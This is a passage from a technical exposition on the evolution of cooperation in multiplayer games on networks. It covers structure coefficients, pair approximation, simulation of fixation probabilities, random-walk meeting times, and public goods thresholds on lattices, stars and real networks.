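The threshold depends only on this mean. Two graphs could have the same m, and hence the same r*, but different values of σ_(d−1), the only coefficient that determines the outcome of the volunteer's dilemma. Solving one linear game is therefore not enough to find the other coefficients.

In multiplayer games, adding strategies also adds coefficients. A two-player game with more than two strategies needs only three, however many strategies it has. But McAvoy and Hauert show in *Structure coefficients and strategy selection in multiplayer games* that with d players and n strategies the number grows like d^(n−1), because the number of ways to divide d − 1 co-players among n strategies grows at that rate. They also give examples of games that cannot be broken down into interactions between fewer players on any population structure, so the extra coefficients are unavoidable.

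Structure coefficients can also depend on the mutation rate. In a well-mixed population, σ for two-player games is the same at every mutation rate, but Wu and colleagues show that the coefficients for three-player games are not. The three coefficients are equal when mutation is rare, and the middle one gains weight as mutation becomes more frequent. The strategy that is more common at one mutation rate can therefore be the less common one at another. On a graph, σ can depend on the mutation rate even with two players. For a cycle of five nodes, Tarnita and colleagues calculate σ = 1.4 for rare mutation, but their simulations gave 1.27 when a fifth of offspring adopted a random strategy.

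### The cycle, where the rule is exact

On a cycle, we can find the coefficients without any closure. The descendants of a single cooperator form one cluster, because only a neighbour's strategy can fill a vacated place, and only the cluster's two boundaries can move. *Evolutionary games on cycles* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2006) analysed two-player games on cycles for three update rules, and the same idea works for larger groups.

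Suppose each node plays one three-player game with its two neighbours, and look at one boundary of a large cluster under death-birth updating:

… C C C | D D D …

If the defector at the boundary dies, the cooperator on its left competes with the defector on its right. That cooperator had one cooperating neighbour and earned a_1, and the defector had none and earned b_0. The cooperator wins with probability 1/2 + w(a_1 − b_0)/4. If the cooperator at the boundary dies instead, the cooperator behind it earned a_2 and the competing defector earned b_1, so the defector wins with probability 1/2 + w(b_1 − a_2)/4. Both deaths are equally likely. The cluster therefore tends to grow if a_1 − b_0 exceeds b_1 − a_2, or

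a_1 + a_2 > b_0 + b_1

The payoffs a_0 and b_2 are missing because nobody stands between two players of the other type, except when a cluster has only one member. Adding up the boundary's tendency over all cluster sizes from 1 to N − 1 includes these cases and gives the condition for a finite cycle:

a_0 + (N − 2)a_1 + (N − 3)a_2 > b_2 + (N − 2)b_1 + (N − 3)b_0

These are the exact coefficients that Peña and colleagues report, before scaling. As N grows, they approach 0, 1/2 and 1/2.

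In the linear public goods game, cooperation is favoured when r > 1.5, compared with r > 3 in a large well-mixed population. Between these values, cooperation is favoured even though a player would earn more by defecting whatever the co-players do. This cannot happen in a well-mixed population, because all the gains from switching to cooperation would be negative, and so would their sum.

In *Multi-player games on the cycle* (2012), van Veelen and Nowak use the other convention for groups, in which every string of neighbouring players of a given length plays a game. With strings of three, each player takes part in three games. The cooperator at the boundary now also plays in the game centred on the defector next to it, where both its co-players defect, so a_0 enters the comparison even for large clusters. Repeating the steps above gives

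a_0 + 2a_1 + 3a_2 > b_2 + 2b_1 + 3b_0

The effect of overlap depends on the game. The last row of the table shows a variant of the volunteer's dilemma in which all volunteers in a group share the cost c equally.

| Threshold in groups of three | Well-mixed | Cycle, one game per node | Cycle, overlapping games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear public goods game, r | 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Volunteer's dilemma, b/c | 3 | 2 | 2 |
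| Volunteer's dilemma with shared cost, b/c | 1.83 | 0.83 | 1 |

Overlap raises the threshold for the linear game but leaves it unchanged for the ordinary volunteer's dilemma, because σ_2 is one half in both cases. With a shared cost and one game per node, volunteering can succeed even when b is less than c. A lone volunteer would lose, but volunteers on a large cycle almost always share the cost with others.

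### Graphs with three or more neighbours

On graphs of higher degree, clusters have irregular shapes, so a modeller can no longer follow a single boundary. Peña and colleagues instead combine pair approximation with a diffusion approximation, which treats the share of cooperators, x, as a continuous quantity with a small average drift and random fluctuations. They again assume death-birth updating and one game per node.

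Pair approximation supplies both parts. The drift is the expression for dx/dt from the previous section, and the variance of the fluctuations is proportional to the number of links between cooperators and defectors. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), which cancels when one compares them. Every value of x then counts equally, and ρ_C exceeds ρ_D if the average of

q(D|D)Δ_D + q(C|C)Δ_C

over x from 0 to 1 is positive. Here Δ_D and Δ_C are again the payoff advantages of a competing cooperator over a competing defector after the death of a defector or a cooperator.

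With three neighbours per node, q(C|C) is (1 + x)/2 and q(D|D) is 1 − x/2. A competing cooperator earns a_3 only if the individual who died cooperated and its own two other neighbours do too. The weight of a_3 in the expression is therefore ((1 + x)/2)³, which averages 45/96. It earns a_0 only if the individual who died defected and both other neighbours defect. That weight is (1 − x/2)((1 − x)/2)², which averages 7/96. The same calculation gives 31/96 for a_1 and 61/96 for a_2. Scaling the four numbers so that they add up to one yields the coefficients:

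| Co-players of one's own type | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed, large N | 36/144 | 36/144 | 36/144 | 36/144 |
| Regular graph, k = 3 | 7/144 | 31/144 | 61/144 | 45/144 |

On average, a player has 2 co-players of its own type on the graph and 1.5 in the well-mixed population. For any degree k, the two means are (k + 1)/2 and k/2. The graph therefore adds half a co-player of the same type, which makes less difference as groups get larger. Inserting m = (k + 1)/2 into the formula for r* gives (k + 1)/2, the same threshold as we found by counting contributions in the previous section.

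In the volunteer's dilemma, a_j is b − c and b_(d−1−j) is b, so the gain from flipping is −c, except when j = d − 1. Then the comparison is between a group in which all volunteer and a group in which nobody does, and the gain is b − c. The rule becomes

b/c > 1/σ_(d−1)

With k = 3, the threshold is 144/45 = 3.2, compared with 4 in a large well-mixed population. If volunteers share the cost, these thresholds fall to 1.20 and 2.08, respectively.

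Other games depend more on the middle of the table. Suppose all four players receive b if at least M of them cooperate, and every cooperator pays c. In the well-mixed population, the threshold for b/c is 4 for every M, because a player's choice is decisive for exactly one value of j and all values have equal weight. On the graph, the threshold is 3.2 if M is 1 or 4, but 144/99, or about 1.45, if M is 2 or 3. The linear game's threshold falls from 4 to 2, which would be a poor estimate for any of these games.

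For the volunteer's dilemma at any degree from 3 upwards, the average over x gives

b/c > k(k + 1)(k − 2) / [(k − 1)² − (k − 1)^(1−k)]

while the well-mixed threshold is k + 1. The two approach each other as k grows. At k = 8 they are 8.82 and 9.

Su and colleagues later derived the same coefficients from a special case of a model with several types of links. This supports the algebra, but any error from ignoring loops would also affect their formula.

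### Comparing graphs across whole sets of games

Thresholds for particular games cannot be used to determine whether a graph helps cooperation in general. Peña, Wu and Traulsen therefore compare the sets of games in which two population structures favour cooperation. If one structure's set contains the other's, that structure is the stronger promoter of cooperation, whatever the game. They call this ranking the containment order.

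The comparison covers cooperation games, in which a player's payoff never falls when more co-players cooperate and is higher under universal cooperation than under universal defection. As j increases, a_j rises or stays level and b_(d−1−j) falls or stays level, so the gain from flipping never decreases. Moving weight from small j to large j therefore cannot reduce the weighted sum.

For one structure to be higher than another in the containment order, it is sufficient that the differences between its coefficients and the other's, taken in order of j, change sign exactly once, from negative to positive, so that it has more weight at large j. For k = 3, subtracting the well-mixed coefficients from those of the graph gives −29/144, −5/144, 25/144 and 9/144, so the graph is higher. Peña and colleagues found the same pattern for every degree from 3 to 100. If their approximation is right, every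 cooperation game that favours cooperators in a large well-mixed population also does so on a large regular graph with groups of the same size.

The cycle also passes the test against a well-mixed population of the same size, with either way of forming groups. With groups of three on a cycle of more than four nodes, one game per node gives a higher value than overlapping games.

Structures can always be ranked this way for two-player games, because σ is a single number. With three or more players the ranking can fail, because the differences can change sign twice, and then each structure favours cooperation in some games where the other does not. For these cases, Peña, Wu and Traulsen propose a second ranking by the volume of each set, which is the share of cooperation games that favour cooperators when payoffs are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. In a large well-mixed population this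 share is three fifths for two players and approaches one half as groups grow. Ranking by volume can compare any two structures, but it treats all payoff lists as equally likely, so it may not hold for the public goods games that people study.

### How to simulate a fixation probability

The formulas for k ≥ 3 rest on an approximation, so they need a test. The basic procedure is short:

1. Put one cooperator on a random node and defectors on all the others.
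2. Apply the update rule until the number of cooperators is 0 or N.
3. Record the result and start again, many times. The share of runs that end in a takeover estimates ρ_C.
4. Do the same with one defector among cooperators to estimate ρ_D.
5. Repeat this for several values of b/c, and find the value at which the two estimates cross.

Peña and colleagues did this for the volunteer's dilemma, with and without a shared cost, on populations of 100 and 500. In the simulations with 100 individuals, they set w = 0.01 and c = 1 and used 10 million runs for each fixation probability. They compared three kinds of regular graph:

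- Random regular graphs, in which every node has k neighbours but the links are otherwise random.
- Rings, in which each node has links to the k/2 nearest nodes on either side. The cycle is the ring with k = 2.
- Lattices, which were a square lattice with four neighbours per node, a hexagonal one with six, and a square one with eight that includes the diagonal neighbours.

This many runs are needed because takeovers are rare and the difference of interest is small. If each run ends in a takeover with probability p, the standard error of the estimated share after R runs is √(p(1 − p)/R). For p = 0.01 and 10 million runs, this is about 0.000031, or 0.3% of p. The standard error of the difference between two such estimates is larger by a factor of √2, about 0.000045.

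To judge whether the sampling error is small enough, we convert it into an error in the threshold. In a large population, near the threshold, ρ_C − ρ_D is roughly w times the weighted sum in the rule. For the volunteer's dilemma with c = 1, this is w(σ_(d−1)b − 1). With k = 8 and w = 0.01, raising b by 1 increases the difference by about 0.0011, so the sampling error corresponds to an error of about 0.04 in the threshold, which is small enough to distinguish 8.82 from 9. With 100,000 runs, the error in the threshold would be 0.4, which is too large to determine whether the graph helped.

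*Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Hindersin, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives a rule for when to stop simulating. The program continues until the number of runs is larger than p(1 − p)/(δε²), where p is the current estimate, ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the acceptable probability of exceeding that error. For an estimate of 0.2, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 1%, this requires more than 1,600 runs.

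For p = 0.01 and ε = 0.0001, the rule requires 99 million runs. As Hindersin and colleagues note, it is very conservative, because it uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. The normal approximation, which is accurate with this many takeovers, gives about 6.6 million.

The rule can also stop far too early when p is small. Hindersin and colleagues suggest starting with at least about 100 runs. If p is 0.01, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 runs ends in a takeover. The estimated variance is then zero, so the program stops with an estimate of zero. A first batch of several thousand runs makes this very unlikely.

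Most runs are short because most mutants soon disappear. Runs in which the mutant takes over are much longer, lasting 9,900 steps on average in a well-mixed population of 100 without selection. Programs can save time by skipping steps that change nothing. Hindersin and colleagues draw the number of such steps from a geometric distribution and jump to the next change. On a graph, a death can change the population only if the individual has a neighbour with the other strategy, so the program only has to consider individuals with such a neighbour.

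In games with a stable mixture, such as the volunteer's dilemma, both strategies can persist for a very long time when selection is strong. Hindersin and colleagues recommend using a counter to stop runs that take too long. Leaving those runs out would bias the estimate, because long runs end in a takeover more often than short ones. If many runs reach the limit, the simulation needs weaker selection or a smaller population.

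A program should also reproduce some results obtained without simulation. The well-mixed population and the cycle have exact solutions, and a graph of ten nodes has only 1,024 arrangements of two strategies, few enough to solve the full system of equations. Hindersin and colleagues found a case where a simulation met its stopping rule but its result was far off. They could detect the error only by comparing it with an exact result.

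### Where the formula failed

Peña and colleagues' simulations agreed well with the predictions on cycles and on all the random regular graphs they tried. On lattices, and on rings with four or more neighbours per node, cooperators needed a higher ratio of benefit to cost than the formula predicted. On rings and lattices with six or more neighbours, the ratio needed in the ordinary volunteer's dilemma was even higher than in a well-mixed population.

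| Neighbours | Well-mixed, large N | Well-mixed, N = 100 | Formula for regular graphs | Simulated rings and lattices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5.21 | 4.46 | Above the formula |
| 6 | 7 | 7.45 | 6.72 | Above the well-mixed threshold |
| 8 | 9 | 9.79 | 8.82 | Above the well-mixed threshold |

The third column shows why the baseline must have the same population size as the graph. When k is 6 or 8, going from an infinite population to one of 100 raises the well-mixed threshold by more than the predicted advantage of the graph. Peña and colleagues used the finite values as their baseline.

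Selection strength does not explain the failure on rings and lattices. In these simulations wN is 1, which is not very small, but the formula agreed with the results for random regular graphs at the same w and N. Rings and lattices differ from those graphs in having many short loops.

The result is surprising because death-birth updating under weak selection always helps cooperation in linear cooperation games, compared with a well-mixed population of the same size. The volunteer's dilemma is also a cooperation game, so this one counterexample shows that these rings and lattices are not above the well-mixed population in the containment order, although the approximate coefficients place every regular graph there.

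### How loops raise the threshold

In the volunteer's dilemma, volunteers gain on competing defectors only where a defector has no volunteering neighbour and so does not receive b. Let P be the probability that all of a defector's neighbours defect, given that the defector competes with a volunteer, averaged over the arrangements that arise without selection. Selection favours volunteering if Pb > c, or equivalently b/c > 1/P, so P is the coefficient σ_(d−1). On a large cycle, P is one half, because the defector's outer neighbour almost certainly defects and its other neighbour, the individual who died, was equally likely to have either strategy.

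Pair approximation assumes that the two competitors are connected only through the individual who died. This assumption fails in triangles, where the competitors are also neighbours of each other. The defector then has a volunteer next to it and earns b, so the pair contributes nothing to P.

The share of possible competing pairs that are neighbours is the graph's clustering coefficient, the probability that two neighbours of a node are neighbours of each other. It is close to zero on large random regular graphs. It is 0.5 on rings with k = 4, 0.6 with k = 6 and 0.64 with k = 8, and it is 0.4 and 0.43 on the lattices with six and eight neighbours. Fewer of these neighbouring pairs consist of a volunteer and a defector than the coefficients suggest, because neighbours often have the same strategy, but pair approximation leaves them out entirely.

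The square lattice with four neighbours per node has loops of four nodes but no triangles. Two competitors diagonal to each other share another neighbour besides the one who died. If one competitor volunteers and the other defects, this shared neighbour is next to a volunteer, so it is more likely to volunteer than the approximation assumes. The defector is therefore again less likely to go without the benefit.

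Loops can also have the opposite effect, because they let the members of a neighbourhood copy one another. This makes neighbourhoods more uniform, so groups without any volunteer become more common. In the simulations on these rings and lattices, the first effect is larger, though this does not follow from the argument alone.

A small fall in P is enough to cancel the predicted benefit of the graph. In a large population with k = 4, the formula gives P = 0.224, which would have to fall by 11% to reach the well-mixed value of 0.2. With k = 6 a fall of 4% is enough, and with k = 8 a fall of 2%. This helps explain why loops reduce the advantage at four neighbours but reverse it at six.

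Loops do not matter in this way in the donation game. Its exact threshold on a regular graph depends only on N and k, so a ring and a random regular graph with the same N and k have the same threshold. Testing a program or formula only on that game would not reveal the problem.

The same limitation affects another form of weak selection, in which payoffs may be large but the two strategies are almost the same. One type cooperates with probability z and the other with a slightly higher probability. A single coefficient is then enough for any number of players, and on highly symmetric graphs it depends only on N and k. Peña and colleagues note that this approach predicts an advantage over the well-mixed population in all cooperation games whenever N exceeds k + 1, so it also fails to predict their results for the volunteer's dilemma on rings and lattices.

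On a graph with many loops, one can instead measure the coefficients by simulation. In a game that pays 1 to a cooperator with exactly j cooperating co-players and nothing to anyone else, the weighted sum is σ_j, so ρ_C − ρ_D is about wσ_j. Since the coefficients add to one, d − 1 such games are enough to find all of them. With w = 0.01 and 10 million runs for each fixation probability, the standard error of each coefficient is about 0.0045. A larger payoff reduces this error, as long as selection stays weak. The measured coefficients apply to every two-strategy game on that graph with the same group size and update rule.

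## Exact weak-selection conditions from random walks

Under weak selection, the effect of payoffs is an average over the arrangements of strategies that arise without selection. Pair approximation estimates this average by ignoring loops. For linear games, we can calculate it exactly by tracing strategies back in time. Allen, Lippner and colleagues did this for two-player games in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2017), and Wang and Su extended the method to linear public goods games with overlapping groups. The method accounts for every loop and allows nodes to have different degrees.

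### Tracing strategies back in time

Suppose payoffs have no influence. Under death-birth updating, each node copied its current strategy from a random neighbour when it last updated. That neighbour had copied the strategy from one of its own neighbours at some earlier time, and so on. The history of a strategy, traced backwards in time, is therefore a random walk between neighbouring nodes.

The walks that start from two nodes, i and j, eventually meet at the same node and share one history from there, so they merge. Nodes whose walks merge quickly have a recent common source and probably the same strategy. The longer the walks take to merge, the more likely a mutation on one of them has made the strategies differ.

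Let the meeting time τ_ij be the expected number of moves, by either walker, until the two merge. It is zero if i and j are the same node. Otherwise, each walker is equally likely to make the next move, so

τ_ij = 1 + ½ (average of τ_lj over the neighbours l of i) + ½ (average of τ_il over the neighbours l of j)

Take three households in a row, numbered 1 to 3. If the walkers start at the two ends, whichever moves first must go to the middle, so τ_13 = 1 + τ_12. If they start at households 1 and 2, half of the time the walker at 1 moves first and meets the other at once. Otherwise the walker at 2 moves first and is equally likely to go to 1, where the two meet, or to 3. This gives τ_12 = 1 + τ_13/4. Solving the two equations gives τ_12 = 5/3 and τ_13 = 8/3, so the two end households are less alike than neighbours are.

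To turn meeting times into frequencies, let rare mutations produce cooperators and defectors equally often, and look only at times when both strategies are present. The average of s_i, which is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, is then one half at every node, and

⟨s_i s_j⟩ = 1/2 − Kτ_ij/4

where K is a positive number that is the same for all pairs and later cancels.

Pairwise comparison leads to the same meeting times. Half of the comparisons leave the strategy unchanged when payoffs have no influence, which slows all walks equally. Birth-death updating needs different equations on irregular networks because some nodes are replaced more often than others.

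### Three steps to a threshold

Wang, Li and Szolnoki divide the method into three steps:

1. Derive the condition for the update rule. Under pairwise comparison, cooperation succeeds if the sum of ⟨(s_i − s_j)(π_i − π_j)⟩ over all links is positive. Under death-birth updating, the sum runs over the two ends of every two-step walk, because these are the nodes that compete for a vacated place. Each walk has a weight of one over the degree of its middle node.
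2. Insert the payoffs of the game and express the result in meeting times.
3. Solve the equations for the meeting times on the chosen network.

A new network requires only the third step, and a new game only the second and third. A new update rule requires all three.

In the second step, a linear game splits into separate contributions. If node l contributes to a game, the average that matters is

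⟨(s_i − s_j)s_l⟩ = K(τ_jl − τ_il)/4

A benefit from l therefore favours i over its competitor j if l's walk merges sooner with i's than with j's. Summing these differences in merging time, weighted by the share of each contribution that reaches i and j, gives the whole condition.

For the donation game it is very short. Let t_n be the average meeting time of two walkers who start at opposite ends of an n-step random walk, where the first node of the walk is chosen in proportion to its degree. Under death-birth updating, with payoffs averaged over neighbours, cooperation succeeds if t_3 > t_1 and

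b/c > t_2 / (t_3 − t_1)

The competitor is two steps from the cooperator. The difference t_3 − t_1 arises because the cooperator's benefits come from nodes one step away from it, which are on average three random-walk steps from the competitor.

### The public goods game on regular graphs

On a lattice, a ring or any other graph whose nodes all have equivalent positions, we can find the averages t_n without solving the full system. Start two walkers at the ends of an n-step walk and let one of them move. They now stand at the ends of a walk of n + 1 steps, which suggests that t_n = 1 + t_(n+1). This is wrong only if the walkers started at the same node. Let p_n be the probability that an n-step walk ends where it began. In that case the true meeting time is zero, whereas the rule has counted one move plus the meeting time of two neighbours, 1 + t_1. Correcting for this gives

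t_(n+1) = t_n + p_n(1 + t_1) − 1

After many steps, the walk is equally likely to be anywhere, so p_n averages 1/N and t_n no longer drifts. This requires 1 + t_1 = N.

The return probabilities follow from the local structure. A walk cannot return in one step, so p_1 = 0. It returns in two steps with probability p_2 = 1/k. To return in three steps it must go around a triangle. A node's neighbour is itself linked to (k − 1)κ of the node's other neighbours on average, where κ is the clustering coefficient, so p_3 = (k − 1)κ/k². The first four meeting times are therefore

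t_1 = N − 1

t_2 = N − 2

t_3 = N + N/k − 3

t_4 = N + N/k + N(k − 1)κ/k² − 4

For the donation game, these values give the exact condition b(N/k − 2) > c(N − 2) from the section on pair approximation.

Suppose every node organises a linear public goods game with its k neighbours, in which each contribution gives every member of the group rc/(k + 1). A player's income includes its own contribution once from its own game, each neighbour's contribution twice, and, for every two-step walk from the player, the contribution of the node where the walk ends. Of the k² such walks, k lead back to the player. With four neighbours this makes 1 + 8 + 16 = 25 contributions, as in the earlier count.

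Under death-birth updating, the competitor is two steps away. The three kinds of contribution therefore enter through t_2 − t_0, t_3 − t_1 and t_4 − t_2, where t_0 = 0. The cooperator pays c in each of k + 1 games. Setting benefits equal to costs gives

r* = (k + 1)² t_2 / [t_2 + 2k(t_3 − t_1) + k²(t_4 − t_2)]

In a large population, we can divide all meeting times by N and drop whatever vanishes. Then t_2 becomes 1, t_3 − t_1 becomes 1/k, and t_4 − t_2 becomes 1/k + (k − 1)κ/k². The three terms in the denominator are 1, 2 and k + (k − 1)κ, so

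r* = (k + 1)² / [k + 3 + (k − 1)κ]

A square lattice with four neighbours has no triangles, and the formula gives r* = 25/7. With eight neighbours, 12 of the 28 pairs of neighbours are linked, so κ = 3/7 and r* = 81/14, or about 5.79. Both results match Wang and Su's published values. Pair approximation leaves out κ and gives 81/11, or about 7.36, for eight neighbours. The formula also works on the cycle, where pair approximation fails. With k = 2 it gives 1.8, the same value obtained by following the boundary of a cluster.

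| Graph, large N | k | κ | Pair approximation, death-birth | Exact, death-birth | Exact, pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 2 | 0 | Not applicable | 1.80 | 3 |
| Square lattice | 4 | 0 | 3.57 | 3.57 | 5 |
| Ring | 4 | 0.5 | 3.57 | 2.94 | 5 |
| Hexagonal lattice | 6 | 0.4 | 5.44 | 4.45 | 7 |
| Square lattice with diagonals | 8 | 0.43 | 7.36 | 5.79 | 9 |

Population size matters too. On a square lattice with four neighbours, the exact death-birth threshold is 3.77 for 100 nodes and 4.6 for 25.

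### Why triangles matter only under death-birth updating

Under pairwise comparison, the competitor is one step away. The same calculation then uses t_1 − t_0, t_2 − t_1 and t_3 − t_2, and the threshold is

r* = (N − 1)(k + 1) / (N − k − 1)

Triangles first affect t_4, because a walk needs three steps to go around one. Pairwise comparison involves competitors one step apart and payoffs from up to two steps away, so its condition includes terms only up to t_3. Death-birth updating adds one step, so its condition includes t_4.

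The same counting shows that triangles do not affect the threshold in the donation game, where payoffs come from only one step away. They also have no effect in the linear public goods game if each node plays a single game, in which case the death-birth threshold in a large population is (k + 1)/2 regardless of clustering. Clustering therefore lowers the threshold only if competitors are two steps apart and groups overlap.

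Triangles help in that case by reducing what the competitor receives. They raise t_4, so the competitor's second neighbours are less similar to the cooperator and therefore less likely to be contributors. They do not change t_2, so a cooperator's own second neighbours are on average no more similar to it than before.

In the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, short loops raised the threshold. The effect of clustering depends on the game and on how groups form, so a high clustering coefficient does not generally indicate that a network favours cooperation.

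For pairwise comparison, the exact threshold equals that of a well-mixed population of the same size with randomly formed groups of k + 1 players. This confirms the result from pair approximation and extends it to small populations and clustered graphs. Using pair approximation, Wang, Perc and Szolnoki found the same agreement for a linear public goods game with several stages and four strategies.

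### The star graph

A star has one hub and n leaves, and because all leaves are equivalent, only two meeting times are unknown. A walker on a leaf must move to the hub, so the meeting time for two leaves is one step longer than for the hub and a leaf. Solving the two equations gives (3n − 1)/(n + 1) for the hub and a leaf and 4n/(n + 1) for two leaves. As n grows, these times approach only 3 and 4, because the hub brings walkers together quickly. On a regular graph with N vertices, the average meeting time of neighbours is N − 1.

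Under death-birth updating, we can find the threshold without these numbers. A leaf that dies always takes on the hub's strategy, because the hub is its only neighbour. Payoffs matter only when the hub dies and the leaves compete for its place. Each leaf plays in its own two-player game and in the hub's game, which has n + 1 players.

All leaves receive the same income from the hub's contributions and from the game that the hub organises, so their payoffs differ only in what they contribute and what their own contribution returns to them in their own game. A cooperating leaf contributes c to each of the two games and gets back rc/2 from its contribution to its own game. It therefore earns more than a defecting leaf if rc/2 > 2c, which gives a threshold of r* = 4 for any number of leaves. Under pairwise comparison, Wang and Su find that the threshold depends on n but approaches 4 as the star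 grows.

In the donation game, a leaf's gift goes entirely to the hub. All leaves receive the same amount from the hub, so a cooperating leaf earns less than a defecting one, no matter how large b is. The meeting times lead to the same conclusion. On a star, walks of one step and three steps both connect the hub with a leaf, so t_3 equals t_1 and the donation-game condition cannot hold.

Wang and Su attribute the difference to "self-reciprocity", the part of a contribution that returns to the contributor, which makes the star's low threshold less impressive than it looks. Contributing raises a player's own payoff whenever r is higher than the harmonic mean of the sizes of its groups. For a leaf on a large star, the harmonic mean of 2 and n + 1 is close to 4, and for the hub it is close to 2. At r = 4, everyone on the star would therefore earn more by contributing, whatever the others did,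 so cooperation can spread there without anyone giving up anything for the group.

### Joined stars, fans and social networks

Joining the hubs of several stars has a stronger effect. The table gives thresholds for very large structures, including a "ceiling fan", in which many triangles share only a hub.

| Network | Payoffs | Pairwise comparison | Death-birth | Birth-death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
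| Star | Averaged | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Star | Summed | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Two joined stars | Averaged | 2.67 | 1.82 | 4 |
| Two joined stars | Summed | 1.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Ceiling fan | Averaged | 5.25 | 3.38 | 5.4 |
| Ceiling fan | Summed | 2 | 2 | 3 |

On two joined stars, a leaf gains from its own contribution only if r is above 4, but with averaged payoffs and death-birth updating, cooperation succeeds from r = 1.82. Between these values, the network favours cooperation even though most players would lower their own payoffs by contributing. On the ceiling fan, players outside the hub gain from their own contributions only if r is above 4.5. Cooperation succeeds there from 3.38 with averaged payoffs and death-birth updating, but only from 5.25 with pairwise comparison.

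Wang and Su checked the method by simulating a 5 × 5 lattice, a star, three joined stars and a ceiling fan, running each setting between a million and a billion times. The simulated thresholds matched the calculated ones. They also tested stronger selection on random and scale-free networks of 100 nodes under pairwise comparison. The calculated threshold was still accurate at w = 0.1, where wN is 10, and was slightly off in one case at w = 0.25.

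To look for general patterns, they calculated thresholds for 260,000 random networks of 100 nodes. Denser networks had higher thresholds. Small-world networks start as clustered rings and lose triangles as links are randomly rewired. Their death-birth threshold rose with rewiring, as the formula for regular graphs suggests. Under pairwise comparison with summed payoffs, clustering raised the threshold instead of lowering it. Making a few nodes much better connected than the rest first lowered the threshold slightly and then raised it, except under birth-death updating.

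Irregular networks can also favour behaviour that harms most of the population. In *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2020) studied producers who pay c once and split a benefit b among their neighbours. Their "rich club" has a small core, whose members are linked to everyone, and a large periphery linked only to the core. Under pairwise comparison, the ratio b/c that producers need to succeed approaches zero as the periphery grows, so they can take over even if the total cost exceeds the total benefit. Once everyone produces, the core collects all the benefits the periphery produces, and each peripheral member gets a payoff close to −c. On graphs where all nodes have equivalent positions, producers never succeed under pairwise comparison.

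### A survey of small networks

There are 12,111 different connected networks with three to eight nodes, and Wang and Su calculated the threshold for every one of them. With averaged payoffs, they found:

| Game and update rule | Threshold of at most 30 | Threshold above 30 | Cooperation never succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, pairwise comparison | 98.64% | 1.31% | Complete graphs only |
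| Public goods, death-birth | 99.12% | 0.83% | Complete graphs only |
| Public goods, birth-death | 99.06% | 0.89% | Complete graphs only |
| Donation, death-birth | 31.65% | 16.83% | 51.52% |
| Donation, pairwise comparison or birth-death | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The threshold is r* for the public goods game and b/c for the donation game. Wang and Su conclude that public goods games have a "fundamental advantage" over pairwise games, because cooperation can succeed on almost any network and under all three rules.

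The limit of 30 strongly favors the public goods game, however. No group in these networks has more than eight members, so once r exceeds 8, contributors get back more than they put in. If a network's threshold is 20, it blocks cooperation for r between 8 and 20, where contributing would benefit each individual. Wang and Su acknowledge that the game may no longer be a social dilemma when r exceeds the group size. The donation game has no such range, since a donor never gets any of the benefit back. Part of the advantage therefore comes from comparing a game that returns a share of the benefit to contributors with one that does not.

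The complete graph shows that repayment alone is not enough. All its nodes take part in the same games and receive the same shares, so defectors earn more than cooperators at any r. Individuals copy whoever earns more, even if everyone would be better off contributing. A contributor's own return can affect this comparison of earnings only if the groups are partly separate.

The best eight-node networks have few links. They range from line-like under birth-death updating to star-like under death-birth updating. The star itself ranks in the top 1% under pairwise comparison and the top 8% under death-birth updating.

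Real networks in the study had high thresholds. For 16 tribes in New Guinea with an average of 7.25 alliance links each, Wang and Su report values between 13.3 and 17.0, depending on the update rule and on whether payoffs are summed or averaged. These values exceed the average group size of 8.25 mostly because the population is small. The formula for pairwise comparison on regular graphs gives 16.0 for N = 16 and k = 7.25, close to the 17.0 calculated for the actual network with averaged payoffs.

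### Larger sets of walkers

With nonlinear payoffs, the condition contains products of more than two variables, so we have to follow more than two walkers. For a set S of nodes, let τ_S be the expected total number of moves before all their walks have merged into one. In each step, one member of the set moves to a random neighbour. If another walker is already there, the two merge and the set shrinks by one. Therefore

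τ_S = 1 + (average of τ_S′ over the sets S′ that one move can produce)

and the chance that all members of S cooperate is 1/2 − Kτ_S/4, just as for pairs. The equations for sets of m nodes involve only sets of m or fewer, so the system is closed.

For the comparison test, τ_S for three nodes can again be calculated from pairs, as half the sum of the three pairwise meeting times. This does not work for four or more nodes, because histories that merge in different ways can have the same pairwise meeting times. The 1/N test requires separate equations even for three nodes.

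A nonlinear game in groups of d can involve d + 1 nodes, counting all d members and a competitor outside the group. The condition contains only sets of nodes that are close together, but random walks from these nodes can reach any part of the network, so on an irregular network we must solve for sets spread across the whole population. The number of sets of m nodes grows roughly as N^m, and the number of operations in standard elimination grows as the cube of the number of equations.

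| Largest set | Example | Sets of this size, N = 100 | Increase in work if N doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Linear public goods game, any group size | 4,950 | About 64 times |
| 3 | Snowdrift game, 1/N test | 161,700 | About 500 times |
| 4 | Nonlinear game in groups of three | 3.9 million | About 4,000 times |
| 6 | Nonlinear game in groups of five | 1.2 billion | About 260,000 times |

The computation time is polynomial in N for any fixed group size, as Allen, Khwaja and colleagues showed, but it soon becomes impractical. Wang and Su note that exact work on nonlinear payoffs in networks of groups has been limited to interactions among at most three individuals.

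*Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) combines merging walks with an approximation to derive thresholds for cooperation in linear public goods games on hypergraphs. To update its strategy, an individual first chooses one of its groups and then a member of that group to copy. The threshold was lowest when individuals chose successful groups but copied a random member. The formulas are not exact because the derivation assumes that correlations between neighbours' strategies are negligible, but they agreed closely with simulations.

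### How large a network can be

Even for pairs, memory becomes a problem. A network of 1,000 nodes has 499,500 pairs, so a full table of coefficients for their equations would have about 250 billion entries, or 2 terabytes at eight bytes per entry. Most entries are zero because a walker can move only to its neighbours, so programs can save memory by storing only the nonzero entries.

According to Wang, Li and Szolnoki, the calculation for a population of about 1,000 needs more memory than a personal laptop has, and the largest population in the literature has about 5,000 nodes. The same laptop can easily simulate a lattice of 160,000 nodes. Wang and Su's examples include a network of 643 political blogs.

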